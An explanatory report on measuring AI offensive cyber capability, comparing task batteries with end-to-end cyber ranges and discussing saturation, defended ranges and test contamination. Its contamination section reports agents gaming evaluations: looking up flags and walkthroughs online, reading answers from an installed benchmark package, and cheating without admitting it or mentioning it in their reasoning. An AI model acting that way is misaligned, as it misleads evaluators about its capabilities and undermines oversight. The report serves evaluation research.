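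Small differences between top models are still hard to detect. The Decoder's first report lists scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, a difference within the margin of error. The earlier scores were 73% for Mythos Preview, from AISI in April, and 66.7% for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's card. Both scores shifted by four or five points within weeks, enough to reverse the order of the models.

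A battery can also show how models improved. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tasks a model can solve separately from how consistently it solves them. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on both measures, especially on harder tasks, and used fewer output tokens per solved task. The researchers left "The Last Ones" out of this analysis because it is a single task.

### Could a range respond more strongly to an improvement?

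Comparing percentage points assumes that an improvement in a model moves both scores by similar amounts, which it may not. In a long chain of steps, small gains in reliability compound. On a hypothetical range with 32 equally difficult steps, where failing any step ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish 52%.

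This improvement would raise the score on a battery of separate tasks at the same level of difficulty by only three percentage points, from 95% to 98%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 590 independent attempts per model, compared with about 32 runs of the range. But a run averages about 20 attempted steps, so the 32 runs contain roughly 640 attempts at a step. The range produces a larger change in score, but no more information per attempted step. Real steps also differ in difficulty, so one hard step can affect the result more than the other 31.

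Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, has used both designs to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's single-skill challenges at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had not solved. On a separate set of 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, but the number of scenarios solved at least once rose only from five to seven. If GPT-5.5 solved the same five and two more, a paired test on those counts would give p = 0.5. Much of the higher average could come from a few scenarios that GPT-5.5 solved more reliably.

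### Do milestone scores help?

Milestone scores can separate models that never finish a range, such as Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. They can also separate models whose completion counts don't differ significantly. Kimi K3's one completion in ten is not quite significantly different from six in ten (p = 0.06), but it averaged 11.5 fewer steps than the leading American models. UK AISI / CAISI cited the averages when they called Kimi K3's performance significantly lower.

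Averages over ten attempts are still imprecise. Mythos Preview's first ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of these, leaving an average of about 18 for the other seven. Even if all seven stopped at the same point, the standard deviation would be about seven steps. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, the six-step difference between the two models would have a p-value of about 0.07, and ten attempts per model would have 80% power only for differences of about nine steps or more. AISI's charts show the lowest and highest result at each token budget. This range shows the spread of results, but it tends to widen with more attempts and does not show how precise the average is.

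Ten attempts at 32 steps provide fewer than 320 observations, because TechInformed describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path, and an agent that stalls never reaches the later ones. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Fixing one weakness might raise such a model's average by many steps, but a large improvement in the skills needed for the second half of the attack might not change the average at all.

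The steps are also unequal. AISI's chart of the results, as The Decoder describes it, marks nine milestones along the 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. An average gives every step the same weight, although one late step may take more skill than several early ones, so a rise from 11 to 16 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 23 to 28. The scores can rank models, but evaluators should be careful about calculating a rate of progress from them.

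"Cooling Tower" shows how much the order of the steps matters. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview's first checkpoint, got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so both models' milestone scores measured little of their ability to attack industrial ones. The newer checkpoint's three completions show that it could handle the industrial steps, but not that it had improved at them, since the first checkpoint might also have managed those steps if it had reached them. Evaluators could test the later skills directly by starting some attempts partway through the chain, but each starting point would become a separate task, turning the scenario into a small battery.

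### The first complete attack

An end-to-end scenario is most informative when a model finishes it for the first time. Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts, against none for Opus 4.6, do not prove that its completion rate was higher (p = 0.21). But even one completion, provided that the agent did not cheat, proves that a model can carry out that whole attack on that network. An average over separate skills cannot prove this. GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4% on AISI's expert tasks and never finished the range, while GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% and did, but nobody could have inferred from those two averages that a complete attack had become possible.

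This makes rare successes valuable, even though they add little to a trend. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked only after two successes, to rule out luck, but one may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous. AISI has built a tool that reduces token use by ending an evaluation once the results are precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of planned runs. The tool collects more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because some tests are run to find even a single rare success.

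A lack of completions proves much less. A model that finishes 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of finishing none of ten attempts, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to complete "The Last Ones". The date of a first completion also depends on how often evaluators try. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in 42. If an evaluator gives newer models more attempts than older ones, the first completion may be due to the extra attempts.

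OpenAI counts a model as passing one of its own 15 scenarios if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so even a rare success can earn a pass. A model with a 20% success rate would pass 97% of the time, so this rule can hardly detect improvement above that rate. Both Mythos Preview checkpoints would almost certainly have passed "The Last Ones" under this rule, which would have hidden the difference between three and six completions. At lower success rates, the result depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials would pass about 56% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about getting around a firewall, GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at that attack, or all three models may have had a similar small chance of success.

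## How soon does each design reach its ceiling?

By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limits of both of AISI's designs. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in the battery, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished both cyber ranges. Models usually work through a battery with a wide mix of tasks over several years, solving the easier ones first, but they can go from never finishing a single range to usually finishing it within months.

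### What a ceiling does to a trend

Suppose a battery has 100 equally difficult tasks, and each generation of a model has four times the previous generation's odds of solving a task. If the first generation solves 50%, the next four solve 80%, 94%, 98.5% and 99.6%. The odds improve at a steady rate, but the gains in score shrink from 30 percentage points to 14, then to about four, then to one. On a plot of the scores, progress would appear to slow. The last two generations differ by about one task, so they look equal, although the later one has four times the odds of solving each task.

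A ceiling also makes the uncertainty lopsided. When a model passes every task, the results put a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit, because there are no failures to show roughly where its ability ends. Time horizons have this problem too. If success never falls as the battery's tasks get longer, curves with horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours may fit the data about equally well. The interval around the estimate then stretches upward, and its upper end depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

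### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. The benchmarks came from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and had to have clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. They test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, not dangerous capabilities, but the same statistics apply to any battery that reports the percentage of tasks solved.

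Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest that seems attainable, which can be below 100%. For example, they cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, many of the problems models often fail have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark is only stagnated, and a better model could still score clearly higher.

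Their saturation index is:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and m is the effective number of test items. R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. If all five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S reaches 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S reaches 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

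The count depends heavily on m. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of items, n, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 100-item test and the fifth scores 90%. Under their rule, m = 10, so the standard error of the gap is 11.7 points, R is 0.43 and S is 0.83, which counts as high saturation. If m were n, or 100, the standard error would be 3.7 points, R would be 1.35 and S would be 0.16, which counts as low.

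So the same two scores can put a benchmark in either category. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full n, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. Using the full n can only lower S, so fewer than 29 benchmarks might have counted as saturated. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

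The categories also don't match an ordinary significance test. Even with m = 100, the five-point gap is not statistically significant, yet it falls in the index's low-saturation category. A gap that is just significant at the 5% level gives an S of about 0.02. Because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, five models that all score 30% would also get an S of 1.

An evaluator with access to repeated runs can do better by estimating the error directly. The margins of error in OpenAI's system card for AISI's expert-level tasks are what about 26 to 34 independent results would produce. If there were 21 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the number of tasks is much closer to that range than its square root, 4.6.

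### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the properties together. Of the benchmarks released in the last 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Age could matter because developers keep optimising for a fixed target or because newer models are better, and the study can't separate these explanations.

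The effect of test size is partly built into the index. More items mean a smaller standard error, which makes R larger and S smaller even if the scores stay the same. This is still a real advantage, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. But more items don't make a test harder, so a test of a thousand easy tasks would reach its ceiling as soon as a test of a hundred.

Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, the p-value would have been about 0.11 (Fisher's exact test). The study therefore doesn't rule out that privacy helps. Evaluators still have reason not to rely on privacy alone, because a model can reach the ceiling of a secret test by becoming more capable.

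Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not delay saturation either. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This fits the idea that difficult content delays saturation, but it is uncertain because the groups still differed in age.

### AISI's time-horizon trend

AISI's cyber battery is an example of a trend running into a ceiling. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the following month, gave the same doubling time for performance in some areas. By February 2026, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks had fallen to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times.

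The February estimate covers models since late 2024 and uses the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trend is based on few models, so AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn, to check whether any one of them was responsible for it. The resulting doubling times were between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. Both checks support a doubling time of four to five months before Mythos Preview.

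Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. Mythos Preview solved the battery's six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's error bars for the two models extend far upward because the tasks are too short to show where the models' reliability would start to fall.

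Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability on their own. A model that could solve 80% of all cyber tasks of this length would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time. AISI has timed few people on these six, so the task lengths are uncertain.

The battery could still show that the two models had broken the earlier trend, but not by how much, because it gives only a lower limit on their horizons. AISI thought it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and testing the next models on the same tasks will not settle the question. If those models also solve all six tasks, their measured horizons can barely rise, so continued acceleration would look much like a halt.

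### A battery fills up one tier at a time

A battery can reach its ceiling for one purpose and remain useful for another. AISI's expert-level tasks could still separate models after the time-horizon estimates had reached their limit. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, compared with around 70% for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview failed about three in ten attempts that spring, even with 50 million tokens per attempt. Since it solved the longest tasks every time, its failures seem to have come mostly from shorter tasks that need deeper expertise.

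Scores on the expert-level tasks had risen quickly, though. AISI reports that no model could complete one before April 2025. The basic tasks have already reached their ceiling. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model has fully solved them since at least February 2026.

In AISI's fixed 70-task subset, 43 tasks are in the two easiest tiers. If the best models solve all 43, only the other 27 can separate them. Suppose a model already solves 19 of those 27. Only the remaining eight tasks could then show that a later model had improved, even though the overall score covers 70. For a task-by-task comparison to be statistically significant (p = 0.03), the later model would have to solve at least six of those eight and fail none that the first model solved.

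The same subset still works for weaker models. In July 2026 AISI used it to compare the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released four to five months earlier. The open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt. A battery therefore stays useful for longer when the evaluator is comparing models that trail the frontier.

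### Biology question sets

Most public question sets in biology had reached their ceiling by mid-2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review by Ho and Berg for the research institute Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider these sets the only kind of test that readers can easily compare across dates and developers, so when the sets saturate, much of the evidence for a trend is lost.

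The three most common public sets differ in difficulty:

- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge, often with questions that resemble a science quiz.
- LAB-Bench tests general research skills, such as finding errors that its makers have inserted into a laboratory protocol.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, including practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

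The first two were largely saturated by June 2025, and only VCT still had room for scores to rise. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, far more than the number of tasks in most cyber batteries, but the questions were too easy for their number to prevent saturation.

VCT also shows that a model can pass the human level without reaching the test's ceiling. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Models had exceeded this score by 2025 and still had a lot of room to improve. The human score is still useful for interpreting results.

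Saturation weakens these tests as safety evidence. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is ambiguous, because a question set leaves out physical skills, equipment and other obstacles. An easy test can therefore rule out danger for weak models, but once every new model scores near the maximum, it can neither rule out danger nor confirm it.

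### What developers and testers conclude from full marks

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added stricter safeguards as a precaution because, in a statement that Ho and Berg quote, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is the level of safeguards Anthropic uses for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Its tests could no longer show that Opus 4 was safe enough to do without these safeguards, although Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous. By June 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with the next threshold. It decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but described the decision as less clear than earlier ones.

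Public cyber tests have followed the same course. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which gives a 93% success rate on Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag tasks. A score that high leaves later models little room to improve. The paper also cites a benchmark study in which success rates on this kind of task rose from 6% to over 75% within 20 months.

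In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that by late 2025 his company already considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its agents combined extra training with human expertise. The claim does not hold for every battery, since AISI's expert tier still separated models in spring 2026, though AISI's tasks are not a public benchmark.

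Slater wants to replace the old benchmarks with longer, more realistic attacks. This is a common response to saturation, and it assumes that end-to-end scenarios will take longer to reach their ceiling.

### Ranges fill up too

AISI published the first results from its two ranges in early 2026, covering seven models, and by May the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had finished both. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, did not finish "The Last Ones" in any of its ten attempts.

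A range can still measure improvement after a model first completes it. "Cooling Tower" left plenty of room for improvement in May, when the best model finished it in only three of ten attempts. "The Last Ones" left less, since by July the leading American models were finishing it in six or seven of ten. Even if a later model finished all ten attempts, its result would not be significantly better than six out of ten (p = 0.09). AISI's usual number of attempts is therefore too small to show that a new model completes this range more often than the best current models, even though they fail about a third of the time. Running more attempts would make further improvement detectable for a while.

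Because small gains at each step compound, the score on a range tends to rise quickly from floor to ceiling. On the hypothetical range of 32 equally difficult steps described earlier, the completion rate rises from 5% to 90% as the success rate per step rises from 91% to 99.7%. That is a 30-fold increase in the odds of success at each step. If each generation of models has four times the odds of the last, the rise takes about two and a half generations. On a battery of equally difficult separate tasks, the same rise in score requires a 171-fold increase in the odds of success on each task, which takes almost four generations.

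A real battery lasts longer still because its tasks vary in difficulty. AISI's includes tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo could attempt in 2022 and others that the best models still failed in 2026. Milestone scores give a range some of this breadth at the lower end by separating models that never finish it. They can't raise the ceiling, because an agent that completes every step already has the maximum score.

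Larger undefended networks can still be difficult. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on eight scenarios from MHBench, an open-source platform for building simulated networks. In one-hour sessions, the model captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag in the four smaller scenarios. On a commercial training network of 15 machines, it captured 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. These results suggest that size still mattered, at least within those time limits and for a model from early 2026, although the researchers conclude that undefended ranges offer diminishing resistance regardless of complexity.

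After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that environments without defences would no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the most capable models or assess trends. It planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. In July its ranges still lacked active defenders, and its list of posts through October 2026 includes no announcement of results from a defended range.

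### What happened when researchers added defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the idea by placing AI agents on both sides. Opus 4.6 attacked each network, first without opposition and then against defending agents that could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond to them. The defenders used either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model. Most of the researchers work at the security company Alias Robotics, and the rest include staff of CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two most realistic exercises.

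The table shows how much the attacker captured under the least and most effective defences in each test.

| Network | No defender | Least effective defence | Most effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 21 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 machines |
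| Two-organisation exercise | 16 machines | 0 machines | 0 machines |

The researchers summarise these results as a reduction in attacker success to between 0% and 55%, but that range covers only the more effective defences. On the six-machine and 30-machine networks, defending a single machine still let the attacker capture 60% to 70% of the flags. In the company exercise, the smaller model's defence did not change the number of machines lost. Opus 4.6's defence roughly halved that number and tripled the time the attacker needed, from about four hours to twelve, but the attacker still took control of the network's central accounts.

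In the two-organisation exercise, the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions when there was no defender, but less than seven hours in one defended case and less than five in the other. In its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, it captured only three machines, so some of the drop from 16 machines to none is due to the shorter time. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure against the smaller model mainly to protections that already existed in the network.

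The zeros on the 30-machine network also need caution because the defenders achieved them by making every server unreachable. That stops an attacker, but a real company's staff and customers need to reach its servers. Evaluators using a defended range should therefore check that ordinary services keep working and count it as a failure if the defender shuts them down.

A score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect score for measuring a trend. On the six-machine network, the strongest defences moved Opus 4.6 from a perfect score to zero. Two other models, one slightly better than Opus 4.6 and one slightly worse, might both capture every machine without defenders and none with them. The intermediate results are more useful because a later attacker could do noticeably better or worse.

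Defending agents also add random variation because they choose their responses afresh in each run, so the same attacker can face a good defence in one run and a poor one in another. In one test on the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 21 flags against a defender and 20 without one, a difference probably due to chance. Defended ranges may therefore need more attempts per model than undefended ones, and AISI's usual ten attempts are already too few to detect any but large changes.

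### Why a harder range starts a new series

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will keep their headroom as AI improves, because attackers and defenders both benefit from better models. This may prevent saturation, but it also removes the fixed standard needed to measure a trend. If this year's best model succeeds in half its attacks against a defender built on the same model, and next year's does the same against an equally upgraded defender, the score stays at 50%, although next year's model might easily beat this year's defender. Uplift trials have the same problem when the comparison group gets better search engines.

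The constant score would still help an evaluator find out whether attackers are gaining on defenders. But to measure growth in attack capability, the evaluator has to keep the defender fixed, including its model, instructions, tools and head start. An open-weight model would suit this purpose because its provider can't change or withdraw it, as AISI notes of such models in general. A fixed defender raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because attackers will eventually get past it reliably.

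Changing the defences also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. In May 2026 AISI said it was building new ranges, improving existing ones and adding active defences. If one model finished six out of ten attempts at "The Last Ones" without defenders and the next finished two out of ten with them, the scores would not show which model was better. AISI would have to run the earlier model on the defended version too, and treat the results as a new series even if the range kept its name.

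Rerunning old models can extend the new series only a short way back. Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones", even without defenders, so it and earlier models would probably score close to zero on a harder version. Only the few models that had nearly mastered the old range would likely score measurably above zero on the new one.

A battery is easier to extend than a range. When AISI adds harder tasks to a battery, the old tasks don't change, so AISI can report a score on them alongside the new total. In a range, each step depends on the ones before it. If a defender becomes active only at step 20, the first 19 steps remain comparable with earlier results, but a defender that watches the whole network from the start changes all 32 steps.

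## What happens to a test once it has been described in public?

A new range starts a new series of scores, so evaluators have good reason to keep using an old one, but publicity can shorten its useful life. If solutions leak, an evaluator may mistake the resulting higher scores for a gain in capability. A leak damages an end-to-end scenario more than a battery, because evaluators can't remove a leaked step from a chain the way they can remove a leaked task from a battery. A general description probably does much less harm than a solution, although nobody seems to have measured its effect on a scenario.

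### Routes of contamination

The text of a test may be in a model's training data. Evaluators can check by asking the model for details that the prompt leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every problem in this set of software tasks. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. A model that reproduces nothing may still have been trained on the test, since models don't reproduce everything in their training data.

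An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test, even if the test appeared after the model's training ended. When CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts, the records of what agents did, it found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had solved a few Cybench tasks by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, report that this happened in at least 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts. Cutting off the internet doesn't completely remove the problem, since agents also found a flag that CAISI had once accidentally left in a configuration file.

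Lookup can have a much larger effect when an agent has a search tool and instructions to use it. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent and ran it with three models on 180 old competition tasks. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solved tasks to 130 across the three models. The transcripts contain 71 cases in which the agent tried to copy a flag or use a published solution, enough to account for the whole gain if most succeeded. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and read the answer from it.

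AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also lists searching online for solutions as a common shortcut. Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check, because the models AISI tested did not consistently admit it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

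A developer may instead train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using the test itself. This is harder to classify as contamination because the model may really have improved at such tasks, while its score overstates its progress on others. Neither a transcript nor a memory check would reveal it. The most useful evidence would be the developer's account of its training data, or the model's results on new tasks that test the same skill in an unfamiliar form.

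Finally, a model may recognise a known test. *AutoPentest* (2025) points out that many practice machines on Hack The Box, a training platform for security testers, have domain names that include the name of the challenge. A model that recognises the challenge could remember a solution or search for one, and it could also behave differently. Evaluators can look for the test's name in the model's written reasoning, or rename everything and see whether the score changes. If the name doesn't appear in the reasoning, the model may still have recognised the test, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

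### The damage from one leak

Suppose someone publishes solutions to ten of the tasks in AISI's 70-task subset. If AISI knew which tasks had leaked and had kept the results for each task, it could drop the ten and rescore every model on the other 60 without running anything again. By the earlier calculation, the smallest rise the battery could reliably detect would grow from about 17 percentage points to 18 or 19. The loss would be worse if the ten included all eight expert-level tasks, because models would reach the maximum score on the remaining tasks sooner.

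Suppose a range has 32 steps, and a model has a 99% chance of completing each step except one hard one, where its chance is 30%. It finishes the range in about 22% of attempts. If a published hint raises its chance on the hard step to 99%, it finishes in about 72% of attempts. In a battery of 32 separate tasks with the same success rates, the same hint would raise the average score by only about two percentage points.

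Once the hard step of an end-to-end scenario is public, the evaluator can't remove it and rescore, because the later steps depend on it. Scores on milestones before that step would still be comparable with older results, but a full walkthrough would compromise those too. *AutoPentest* warns that public solutions usually contain both the attack path and suggested commands. If an evaluator had two ranges, one published walkthrough would compromise half of its scenarios.

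### How much does a general description reveal?

AISI's ranges have had a good deal of publicity, but no solution is known to have been published. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, summarise the general phases of "The Last Ones", such as stealing credentials and moving between machines, which are common to many attacks on corporate networks. The summary omits the configuration of the machines, the specific vulnerabilities and the solution, so a model that had memorised it would still have most of the work to do.

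In one test, even a far more detailed description did not enable models to finish the task. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes four models' attempts at ten Hack The Box machines. The evaluators told the models about the target environment, the types of vulnerability present and the intermediate steps to complete. None of the models fully compromised any machine, although they completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps on average. A stronger model might have made better use of the same information. The evaluators reported no runs without the description, so it may still have helped the models complete more steps.

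Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, compared the effects of finding an answer and finding only its context, though they used medical questions. They recorded what Tongyi Deep Research, a web-searching agent, found while answering. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, it was right 97.5% of the time when it had found a page with both the question and the answer. It was right only 61.7% of the time when it had found the question's wording or source without the answer, compared with 84.4% when its searches had merely returned links to sites that host such material. The agent may have found more context for harder questions because it searched longer, so the lower score doesn't mean that context hurts, but there is no sign that context without the answer helps.

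No published experiment appears to compare a model's scores on an end-to-end scenario with and without a public description of it. AISI could run one on "The Last Ones" by including its own public summary in the prompt for only some attempts. Detecting even a large effect would take around 40 attempts with the summary and 40 without. The experiment would probably overstate the effect of publication, because a model can use a summary in the prompt more easily than one in its training data.

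The closest measurement of the effect of publication is for batteries. Lee and colleagues tested three models on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition tasks from 2017 to 2023, and on five competitions that were still running in 2025. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the new ones. Rough ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, suggest that the two sets are about equally difficult, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

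The researchers also told the agent not to use prior knowledge of the task. Across two models, the number of old tasks solved fell from 49 of 360 to 35. They attribute much of this drop to contamination, but a model can't reliably ignore its training on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. If the results were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

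The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks. This could mean that exposure inflated all three scores by similar proportions, in which case a comparison between developers would still be valid. However, the models' scores on the new competitions differed by only a few solved tasks, so their order there may be partly due to chance.

### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

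In March 2026 METR checked whether public tasks were inflating its time horizons for software work. Solutions are public for about 15% of its roughly 230 tasks: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of 157 from a broader set called HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. METR then recalculated each model's 50% horizon using only the private tasks.

Most models' horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If horizons double about every four months, as AISI estimated from METR's data, that difference equals roughly three months of progress. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

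Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program perform better by some measure, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect an estimate near the limit of its suite.

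That explanation is plausible, but the horizons alone can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench. A model that was unusually good at optimisation would show the same drop as a model that had seen the solutions. Anthropic denied training on the tasks themselves, which doesn't rule out training on similar ones. A 40% drop is also not very large compared with METR's usual uncertainty, which often extends to half or double the estimate. A better test would be to write new private optimisation tasks of similar length and run Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on them. If Opus 4.6 led by as much as it does on RE-Bench, there would be little reason to suspect exposure.

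### When the tasks are faulty too

Broken tasks, like some in SWE-bench Verified, make the effect of exposure even harder to isolate. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a public software project and has automatic tests for the fix. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the problem description never mentions, such as a function with a particular name. A skilled programmer could write a working fix and still fail, while a model that had seen the original fix might know the name and pass.

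GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that later versions of the software had it. The model could have learned this from the project's release notes without seeing the benchmark. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had solved, so they may account for much of that rise or very little.

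OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect models' exposure to the benchmark. It had good evidence that models had seen some of the problems and that this could help them, but it did not estimate how many points exposure added.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of exposure there, but it has since retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were weak enough to pass incomplete fixes.

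The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, even by the lower count. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, it guessed the missing requirements, or it had seen the solutions. The second audit looked for faulty tasks and did not measure exposure, so the contribution of each is unknown. An evaluator who finds a gap between public and private scores should check both sets for faults before attributing the gap to contamination.

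### Canary strings and withheld solutions

A canary string is a unique marker that test makers put in a test's files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. If a model can later reproduce the marker, its training data probably included some of the files. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), mentions a benchmark that uses canaries to monitor whether this happens.

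Canaries work only if developers filter their training data for them. They also miss copies without the marker, such as a competitor's blog post explaining how to solve a task, and they don't stop an agent from looking up the answer during a test. OpenAI also recommends protecting published tests with passwords. These measures take little effort and suit both designs, but a single unmarked walkthrough can still spoil a scenario.

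Evaluators can also publish a task and withhold its solution. This works until someone else publishes one, which often happens soon after a public competition. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, one research team avoided Hack The Box because so many solutions were public. Ranges have an advantage, since outsiders can't write a walkthrough of a network they have never had access to.

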